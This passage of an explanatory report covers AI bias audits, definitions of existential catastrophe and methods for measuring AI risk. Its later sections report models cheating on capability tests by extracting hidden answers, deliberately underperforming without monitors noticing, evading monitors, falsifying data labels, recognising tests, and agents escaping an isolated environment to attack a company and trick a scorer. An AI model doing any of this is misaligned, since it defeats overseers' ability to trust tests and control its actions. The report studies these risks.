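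BBQ yields an accuracy and a bias score for each kind of context. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the bias score for informative contexts in terms of the stereotyped answers as a share of all answers other than "unknown". Rescaled so that an even split scores zero, it is

bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

For ambiguous contexts, BBQ multiplies the bias score by the share of questions the model gets wrong. Researchers usually report both scores on a scale from −100 to +100. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) treats values near zero as low bias.

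Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 900 of 1,000 ambiguous questions, guesses on the other 100, and picks the stereotyped person in 80 of those guesses. The first formula gives 0.6. Multiplying by the error rate of 0.1 gives 0.06, or 6 on the wider scale, which looks very good even though 80% of the guesses followed the stereotype. This may be a reasonable way to score a chatbot that is free to decline. The bank, however, tells its model to return "approve" or "refuse", so the model can't avoid guessing by answering "unknown". Accuracy on the informative questions also depends on how well a model reads, so the result partly reflects general ability.

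AI developers have published BBQ results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks at release. Anthropic, for example, included them in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. These scores allow a rough comparison between models, but BBQ does not test how a model handles loan applications.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a test closer to the bank's situation, called Discrim-Eval, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model draft 96 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a mortgage, issue a visa or grant parole, and kept the 70 that were well formed and in which "yes" was good for that person. They then made a version of each decision for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 prompts. Human raters gave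 the drafts an average quality of 4.76 out of 5.

The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to "yes" and converted it into log odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The discrimination score is the difference in log odds between each group and a 60-year-old white man. Zero means no difference, and a score of +1 raises a 50 percent chance of "yes" to 73 percent. The scale keeps small gaps visible when nearly everyone gets a "yes", but the same score can correspond to quite different numbers of people. At a starting chance of 95 percent, +1 adds only about 3 points. And if a bank always takes the more likely answer, a shift from 60 to 80 percent changes no decisions.

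Tested this way, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over white men, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial effect was much smaller when only a name indicated race, and for Black names it was no longer statistically significant. The pattern held when Tamkin and colleagues rewrote the questions in other styles, from bullet points to sloppy typing, although emotional wording made it stronger. Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal, or an instruction to ignore demographic details, reduced the average score to about 0.15, which would change an even chance by about 4 percentage points.

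### Applications that differ only in a name

In a paired audit, researchers write an application, copy it, and change only a name or another sign of group membership. Economists developed the method to test employers. In the best-known study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with invented CVs and found that those with white-sounding names received about 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

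*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) applies the method to mortgages. Its 1,500 paired prompts combine 15 Black-associated and 15 white-associated names with 20 credit score bands, 15 bands of loan size relative to house value, and ten American counties. Incomes run from $40,000 to $150,000 and loans from $200,000 to $1 million. This range matters because a model may treat two names alike when an applicant is clearly safe but differently when the case is doubtful. In the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, the approval gap was largest among applicants with low credit scores.

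Pairing Black and white applicants who have the same finances makes small gaps in loan approval much easier to detect. Suppose an audit has 1,500 pairs, and in 90 of them the model approves only one applicant, the white applicant in 60 pairs and the Black applicant in 30. The gap is 30 out of 1,500, or 2 percentage points. Chance would typically shift that difference by about √90, or 9.5 pairs, so a difference of 30 is clear evidence of a gap. Now suppose the audit compared 1,500 Black and 1,500 white applicants with unrelated finances, and about half of them got loans. Chance alone would typically shift the gap by 1.8 points, so a true gap of 2 points could easily go unnoticed.

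The design detects only differences that the name causes. The postcode model would pass because it doesn't use the name, and both copies of an application have the same address. A paired audit therefore tests for disparate treatment and can miss even extreme disparate impact.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether models that show little bias on simple prompts still do so when the prompt looks more like real work. They took 111 real CVs from information technology, varied the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results average over the four. With the simple prompt, which followed earlier studies, four models that anyone can download showed racial gaps in interview decisions of at most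 about 2 percentage points.

The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompt. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason in writing before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

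Wherever these gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused them, but deleting it made little difference. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the researchers changed the candidate's race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Anonymising the CVs also did not remove the bias, since models favoured candidates in alumni networks at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those at Georgetown or Emory.

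College membership could signal things other than race, but the best evidence that race mattered comes from a safeguard the researchers tried. Using a separate set of invented cases, they calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between prompts about Black and white people. They then shifted the activity along the direction of that difference to the midpoint between the two groups while the model read the CVs. This also reduced the college gap, and it kept every gap they measured in the downloadable models under 2.5 points.

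The results of these tests differ. Bowen and colleagues found models that disadvantaged Black borrowers, while Claude 2.0 and the hiring models favoured Black applicants. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no racial or sex disparity in how 24 model configurations handled 50 medical cases, apart from small differences within some models that favoured Black patients. Some of this variation must come from the models and some from the task and the wording, so it makes little sense to describe a model's bias with a single number for all tasks.

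### Benchmark scores and harm in use

This variation supports the main criticism of these tests, that a good score may not predict how a model treats people once an organisation uses it. Karvonen and Marks call current bias benchmarks potentially misleading for this reason. They argue that if a careers page can bring back a bias that developers have worked hard to remove, biases that receive less attention are probably common too. Their result seems to conflict with Tamkin and colleagues' finding that the pattern survived rewriting, but those rewrites mostly changed the tone of a question, not the circumstances of the decision.

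The hiring study is itself a simulation. Most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description, it compared only Black with white candidates and male with female candidates, and no employer acted on the answers. It shows that a simple test can fail to predict the results of a more realistic one. Researchers would have to compare test scores with the records of organisations that use the models to learn how well either test predicts real harm.

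Researchers who build such tests acknowledge their limits. Tamkin and colleagues do not consider a good result sufficient grounds for using a model in high-stakes decisions. *What's in a Name?* (2024), an audit of the advice that models give about people with different names, warns that this kind of audit is not a comprehensive test for bias and recommends it as an inexpensive routine check before release. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. If a model treats two otherwise identical applications differently in a simple prompt, it has a problem worth investigating, but a good result shows only that the model passed on that prompt. Tests on invented cases can also cover uses that do not exist yet, and they put no real applicant at risk.

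One argument for BBQ is that every question includes a correct option, so a stereotyped answer shows that bias changed what the model did. This is closer to harm than an association between words inside the model. The argument holds for the questions themselves, but it doesn't establish whether the same model would make a similar error when assessing a mortgage application.

A more practical answer is to test the system that people will use. The pain study proposes a separate audit for each configuration an organisation deploys, with several names per group so that one unusual name can't decide the result. Auditors would also report a noise floor, meaning how much the answers vary when the patient's identity stays the same, and the smallest effect the audit could have detected. Without that last figure, a finding of "no bias" may only mean that the audit was too small. The study obtained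 its own result with single prompts and short answers, and it leaves open whether that result holds with longer records, dialect and the stigmatising language that real notes contain.

The bank could run its own loan prompt on a few thousand paired applications before it starts, and again whenever it changes the model or the instructions. It should also compare actual approvals, interest rates and repayments between groups, because the paired test would miss a proxy such as the postcode. Where loan officers make the final decision, they may follow the model's advice in some cases and overrule it in others, so the bank can learn who got a loan only from its records. Approval records alone could still mislead the bank, because a model that marked Black applicants down for their names could approve both groups at the same rate in a year when Black applicants had better finances than white applicants.

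## What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its usual meaning in a 2002 essay, which defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Bostrom's 2013 version, which refers instead to the destruction of that life's potential "for desirable future development". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the range of futures still open to it.

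Bostrom's definition is about intelligent life that began on Earth, and Ord's is about humanity. Ord counts as humanity any new kinds of moral agent that people give rise to, which narrows the difference. The difference would still matter if a plague killed every human but spared an animal whose descendants later became intelligent. Humanity's potential would be gone, but that of Earth-originating intelligent life might survive.

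### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

Both definitions cover catastrophes that leave people alive. In an unrecoverable collapse, the survivors permanently lose the ability to run anything like a civilisation. In a permanent dystopia, civilisation continues, perhaps with advanced technology, but in a terrible condition that nobody can change. For example, a small ruling group might use AI surveillance and obedient robot soldiers to make revolt impossible. Ord also describes dystopias that nobody wants but that people cannot coordinate to leave. A regime that permanently oppressed one group while everyone else prospered would be harder to classify.

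A global catastrophe is very large worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover. The possibility of recovery, rather than the number of deaths, distinguishes it from an existential catastrophe. A war that killed seven billion people would be a global catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt, while a permanent dystopia would be an existential catastrophe even if it began without killing anyone. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because people living through a collapse could only guess whether their descendants would recover.

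The U.S. Code defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It has a separate term, global catastrophic risk. In an assessment for the Department of Homeland Security, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) apply that term to events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation at a global scale.

| | Do people survive? | Can humanity recover? | Ord's definition | Federal law |
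|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | Existential | Existential |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Yes | No | Existential | Global catastrophic |
| Permanent dystopia | Yes | No | Existential | Arguably global catastrophic |
| Global catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Not existential | Global catastrophic |

Some critics think that all these definitions exclude too much. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that Bostrom set the threshold unnecessarily high and relegated planetary-scale violence to a lesser category. Bostrom could answer that he was sorting catastrophes by whether humanity can recover, and that one humanity survives may still be appalling. The criticism is stronger against people who use the categories to decide which harms deserve money and attention.

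### The legal threshold of 50 people

State lawmakers use "catastrophic" for much smaller events. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

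- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model did at least one of three things: gave expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

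New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same thresholds and the same three conditions, according to the New York State Senate's amended text. It adds that a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Federal officials have tried to override state AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that none of their main attempts up to late November was a statute.

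Legislators in both states changed the threshold number of victims. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul first signed, in December 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

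An incident that killed 51 people would cross the current threshold, but killing all eight billion people alive would mean about 157 million times as many deaths. An incident can also qualify without any deaths. If the imaginary bank's model counted as a frontier model, its agent could cross the threshold by carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack that destroyed $1.1 billion worth of another company's data. Unfair mortgage refusals would not qualify, however many there were, because refusing a loan is not one of the three kinds of conduct. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the California act focuses on catastrophic risk rather than more immediate risks such as bias.

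A low threshold is sensible for a law because officials can investigate an incident with 51 victims and fine the company, while nobody could enforce the law after an extinction. A model that escapes its developer's control and injures 60 people may also be a warning of something worse. The single-incident condition is harder to defend because it leaves out damage that builds up over years in many places.

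### One overwhelming event or many small ones

In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord also takes a catastrophe to be a "single decisive event rather than any combination of events that is bad in sum". Kasirzadeh calls the corresponding view of AI the decisive hypothesis. On this view, a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) abruptly kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

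Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It acquires computers, energy and factories, each of which makes it better at acquiring more. It also stops people from switching it off, because it would make fewer paperclips if they did. Eventually it takes the resources people need to live, or uses their bodies as raw material.

The illustration relies on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very capable system's goal need not include human welfare. The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, help achieve many different final goals.

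Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A system with the general intelligence to surpass humanity could presumably reflect on its goals, while one that only finds means to a fixed end might never become that capable. Defenders can reply that a system might reflect on its goal and keep it, and that skill at planning, persuasion and hacking could be dangerous enough on its own. The paperclip story also assumes that one system gains access to every important part of society and that nothing effectively opposes it. Other AI systems might do so, though their own goals might also be bad for people.

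Kasirzadeh mainly objects that the decisive hypothesis leaves out another route to existential catastrophe. Under her accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes a permanent collapse. In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and documents have destroyed public trust, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents, a blackout that a healthier society might have got through. Markets crash, riots spread, hospitals and communications fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

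One objection is that past civilisations collapsed and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are much more closely connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 turned from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. This explains how a collapse could become worldwide but not why it would be permanent. The world also recovered from the pandemic's economic shock. Her scenario ends with a possible irreversible collapse, and its weakest part is the step from global to existential catastrophe.

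Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it directs attention to early warning signs and critical thresholds. She leaves it to other research to find those thresholds and proposes simulations to test the hypothesis. Until someone does that work, the hypothesis gives regulators a reason to look at combined effects but no way to tell how close society is to collapse.

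The two hypotheses are also more similar than their names suggest. The blackout in Kasirzadeh's story is in a sense a decisive event, since the collapse might not have happened without it. Someone could accept both Ord's definition of a catastrophe and Kasirzadeh's account of what might cause one.

### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that might have no trigger. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do people's work more cheaply, a company or ministry that replaces its staff gains an advantage, and its competitors feel pressure to do the same. As companies and governments depend less on people, they have less reason to take people's interests into account. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society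 this way without a sudden leap in AI abilities or any openly hostile AI.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one path from widespread use of AI to job losses, and then to people being unable to afford basic necessities. This could end in extinction, or in a permanent dystopia where people survive at the mercy of institutions that no longer need them. According to the paper, much of the prevention is likely to depend on how societies adopt AI and provide for people's needs, because there is no single dangerous system to test or switch off.

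One objection is that workers who lose their jobs still have votes, and some have savings. If they own part of the AI economy, they could live well without working. Slow change also gives them time to notice and respond. Supporters of the argument can answer that votes and property protect people only while institutions respect them, and they expect institutions to have less and less reason to do so. We don't know how much power people could keep without being economically useful, and there are few close historical parallels.

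Humanity could also lose influence without suffering a catastrophe. If AI systems governed well and people could take back control whenever they wanted, humanity's potential would be intact. Anyone arguing that the loss would be an existential catastrophe therefore has to show that it would be both harmful and irreversible.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a particular problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario, because mass unemployment, trade conflict and attacks on power grids could also interrupt the supply of chips, electricity and investment that AI development needs. It matters less for the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues if the AI systems needed to replace most workers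 arrive before any serious disruption.

### Why extinction might be worse than eight billion deaths

Derek Parfit compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1 percent could rebuild and civilisation might last for a very long time. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater.

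A rough calculation shows the scale of what he had in mind. With eight billion people alive today, the second war kills 80 million more than the first. Now suppose that humanity could otherwise last as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years, of which it has used about 300,000. If the population stayed at eight billion and people lived for 80 years, there would be 100 million births a year:

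100 million × 700,000 years = 70 trillion future people

That is 8,750 future people for every person alive now. If the absence of each one counts as a loss comparable to a death, the total loss is far greater than the eight billion deaths. Unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia also destroy most of the future's value, which is why Bostrom and Ord group them with extinction.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how long humanity would otherwise survive. David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that people who think extinction is likely should place less value on preventing any one catastrophe, since another may soon follow. For example, if other causes had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity every year, humanity's expected future would be about 1,000 years, or 100 billion people instead of 70 trillion. The usual reply is that the danger will fall once humanity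 gets through a risky period, but this is a further prediction that needs its own defense.

The argument also requires that future lives count as much as present ones. Economists often discount future benefits, and at a rate of 1 percent a year, 100 million births a year, continuing forever, are worth only 10 billion births today (100 million ÷ 0.01). Many philosophers reject this discounting because they think suffering matters just as much if it happens later. The future lives must also be good on the whole, since nobody would regret losing a future that was mostly misery. The most disputed premise is that it is a loss if people are never conceived.

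Some arguments about the future don't depend on adding up lives. Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), imagines that we will all live out our normal lives but humanity will end soon after. He argues that many things people now do, such as searching for a cure for cancer, would seem much less worthwhile. If so, the prospect of extinction would harm people already alive, even without shortening their lives.

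### Counting only people who will exist anyway

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Few people think a couple who decide against having children have wronged the children they might have had. Extinction would still be terrible on this view, because eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. But Parfit's second war would be worse than his first only by 80 million deaths, because the trillions of people who were never born would not count.

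John Broome raised a problem for this neutrality in *Weighing Lives* (2004). Suppose a couple can have no child, a child who lives happily to 40, or the same child living happily to 80. If adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, each version of the child's life is exactly as good as having no child, so the two must be equally good. Yet the longer life is plainly better for the child. Defenders can avoid the contradiction by saying that having a child and having none are incomparable in value instead of equally good, but this makes it harder to say how strongly we should prefer one future to another.

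Permanent dystopia raises a different difficulty for person-affecting views. A new regime would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations nearly everyone alive would not have existed without it. If their lives were poor but still worth living, the regime would not have made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. On a strict person-affecting view, there is therefore little to object to in such a dystopia once the people who remember anything better have died, which is hard to accept.

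The person-affecting view of extinction is more plausible, and it still gives governments a strong reason to prevent extinction. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that the benefits to people alive today would justify much more spending than the United States now allows. Their argument depends on the probability of catastrophe being high enough, but not on there being trillions of future people.

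## How the risk of existential catastrophe is measured

How much a government should spend to prevent an existential catastrophe depends on how likely one is. Researchers can't calculate that likelihood from past frequency because no such catastrophe has happened, and it isn't clear which years without one should count as evidence.

Laplace's rule of succession, a way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, shows why this risk is difficult to measure. After n years without the event, the rule puts the chance for the next year at 1 / (n + 2). Counting the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT gives one in six, while counting the 300,000 years that humans have existed gives about one in 300,000. Neither estimate is very useful, because four years is too short a record and AI did not exist for nearly all of the 300,000.

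Researchers cannot measure the risk of existential catastrophe by waiting for one to happen, because extinction would leave nobody to study it, and the survivors of an unrecoverable collapse could not use what they learned to prevent one. People can also only look back on a history that they survived. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that this leads us to underestimate the risk of extinction, since our history would contain no human extinction whether the risk had been low or high. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas denies that there is any such bias, since long survival is more likely if the risk is low. The dispute matters little for AI because its record is so short.

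Researchers therefore study things that would have to come before a catastrophe. For the imaginary bank's agent, they could ask whether the model can break into other computers, whether it tends to, and whether anything would stop it.

### What a model can do

A capability test measures what an AI system can do when it tries. If the bank's model cannot break into a well-run network even when instructed to, its agent will not do so by accident. That would rule out one route to a large disaster, at least until the bank changes models.

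The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test this ability. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

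Ten attempts are too few to show precisely how often the model would succeed. The exact 95 percent interval, meaning the range of success rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 7 to 65 percent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce an improvement at least this large nearly one time in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

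It matters more that the models succeeded at all than how often they did, because an attacker can keep trying. Failures are less informative than successes. The April version could not complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, but a month later the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also expects models would do better if it let them run longer.

These networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but cannot say whether it could attack a well-defended one. AISI's separate set of shorter tasks is now too easy to measure how much better the next model is, because Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in every attempt.

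Another feared route to catastrophe is someone using AI to make a biological weapon. Language models do well on written biology tests, but a beginner also needs manual skill. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease. Four people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6 percent).

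The trial does not rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without, but so few participants succeeded that they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also tended to get further before they failed.

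Hong and colleagues warn against treating this result as a worst-case estimate. The trial used models from mid-2025 and did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The result is still a reason to distrust written tests as a guide to what a beginner could do.

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had difficulty estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different estimates, depending on how it counted the cheating.

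| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, basing this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied.

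Capability tests also depend on the model trying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra can deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI found this by pushing the model to evade the monitors, so the result is not evidence that Astra does this unprompted. But a low score is less reassuring when a model can do this.

### Company thresholds

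AI companies use capability tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

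In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI collected 20 more recent ones. While working on them, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

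This is strong evidence of ability, although OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged whether its own model had crossed it. Unlike the casualty thresholds in state law, the Critical threshold is defined by what a model can do, so a model can cross it before anyone has been hurt. That makes it useful for deciding when to act, but it does not measure the probability of an existential catastrophe, and nobody has worked out how much that probability rises when a model crosses the threshold.

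### What clean test runs can show

A propensity test is a test of what an AI system tends to do when it has the choice. Suppose the bank runs its agent 2,000 times on realistic payment work, and the agent never does anything outside its permissions. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The probability of n clean runs in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

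n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, 2,000 runs without a failure put the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.15 percent. An agent that does a million runs a year could still fail 1,500 times at that rate. A sample of 2,000 is therefore far too small to rule out a rare failure, though it was more than enough to establish a 20-point gap in loan approvals.

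The bank might accept one failure in 100 million runs, which at its volume would be one a century. To bound the failure rate at that level, it would need about 300 million runs without a failure. At a minute each, these would take 570 years one after another, or about seven months if split among a thousand copies of the agent.

Even then, the bank would know only how often the agent fails, and hardly any failure would endanger humanity. The bank would not learn q, the probability that a single failure grows into an existential catastrophe, by running the agent on payment tasks. With 1,500 failures a year, the annual risk is about 1,500 × q, which is about one in 700 million if q is one in a trillion and 0.15 percent if q is one in a million.

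The rule of three also relies on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent. Repeating one prompt 2,000 times does not test 2,000 situations.
- The test runs have the same mix of tasks, tools and difficulties as real work.
- The model, its instructions and its surroundings do not change afterwards.
- The testers notice every failure.
- The model behaves the same way in a test as it does in real use.

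An experiment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a measured failure rate depends on the situations tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, and Astra never falsified any. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015 percent for the failure rate in the second set, less than a tenth of the rate in the first. A bank that tested only the longer prompt would get an accurate result for that prompt, but would underestimate the failure rate if its staff used the shorter one.

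### When a model recognises the test

Astra may often have broken the last assumption in the list. In Apollo's tests, its written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 41 percent of samples at one setting and 51 percent at the highest. Suppose the bank's agent recognises half of its 2,000 test runs as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,000 runs are informative, so the upper bound doubles to 0.3 percent.

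That calculation is generous, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and the tests it does not recognise may not be typical of the situations that matter. If it recognises every test, runs without misbehaviour cannot bound its failure rate in real use, however many there are. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), given Astra's awareness of being tested and the short time available for testing.

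Other evidence suggests that test recognition does not explain all of Astra's improvement. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and simulated how Astra and Sol would continue each one. An automated monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed that it suspected a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol, though this method misses any suspicion the models did not write down. The simulations were fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 43 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the simulations were perfectly realistic.

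Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour quite openly, which METR found reassuring in one respect because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to hide them. Astra shows fewer faults than Sol, and OpenAI also finds Astra's reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. The improvement may well be real, but a lower fault count alone does not show whether a model is safer or just better at concealment.

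### Testing the safeguards

Testers can assume that a model will misbehave, or that a criminal will misuse it, and check whether anything prevents the harm. For the bank's agent, they could plant hostile instructions on web pages it reads. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, tried 1,810 of them on a version of Astra with safeguards. OpenAI reports that an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed an estimated 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent against Sol. In OpenAI's own tests with prompts designed to get round a model's training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, and Sol refused 59 percent.

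Success rates of several percent are far above one in 100 million, so companies combine safeguards. Suppose the bank has a filter and a monitor, and each misses one attack in 100. If their misses are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 gets past both, but if the same trick defeats both, the figure is one in 100. Testing each safeguard separately cannot show which figure is right.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is especially likely to fail when the model misbehaves, because the same model writes the reasoning. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when the company asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Testers can also try only the attacks that they or their tools come up with. In many extinction scenarios, the AI system is more capable than the people who tested its safeguards and might find an attack they missed.

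### The incidents of July 2026

During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to trick it.

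The incident shows that large numbers of agents can attack a real company while their developer believes they are isolated. This should persuade people who doubted that it could happen outside a thought experiment. The incident is much weaker evidence about the later steps in an extinction scenario, because the agents apparently attacked to get a better test result, the attack ended, and investigators reconstructed it. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack.

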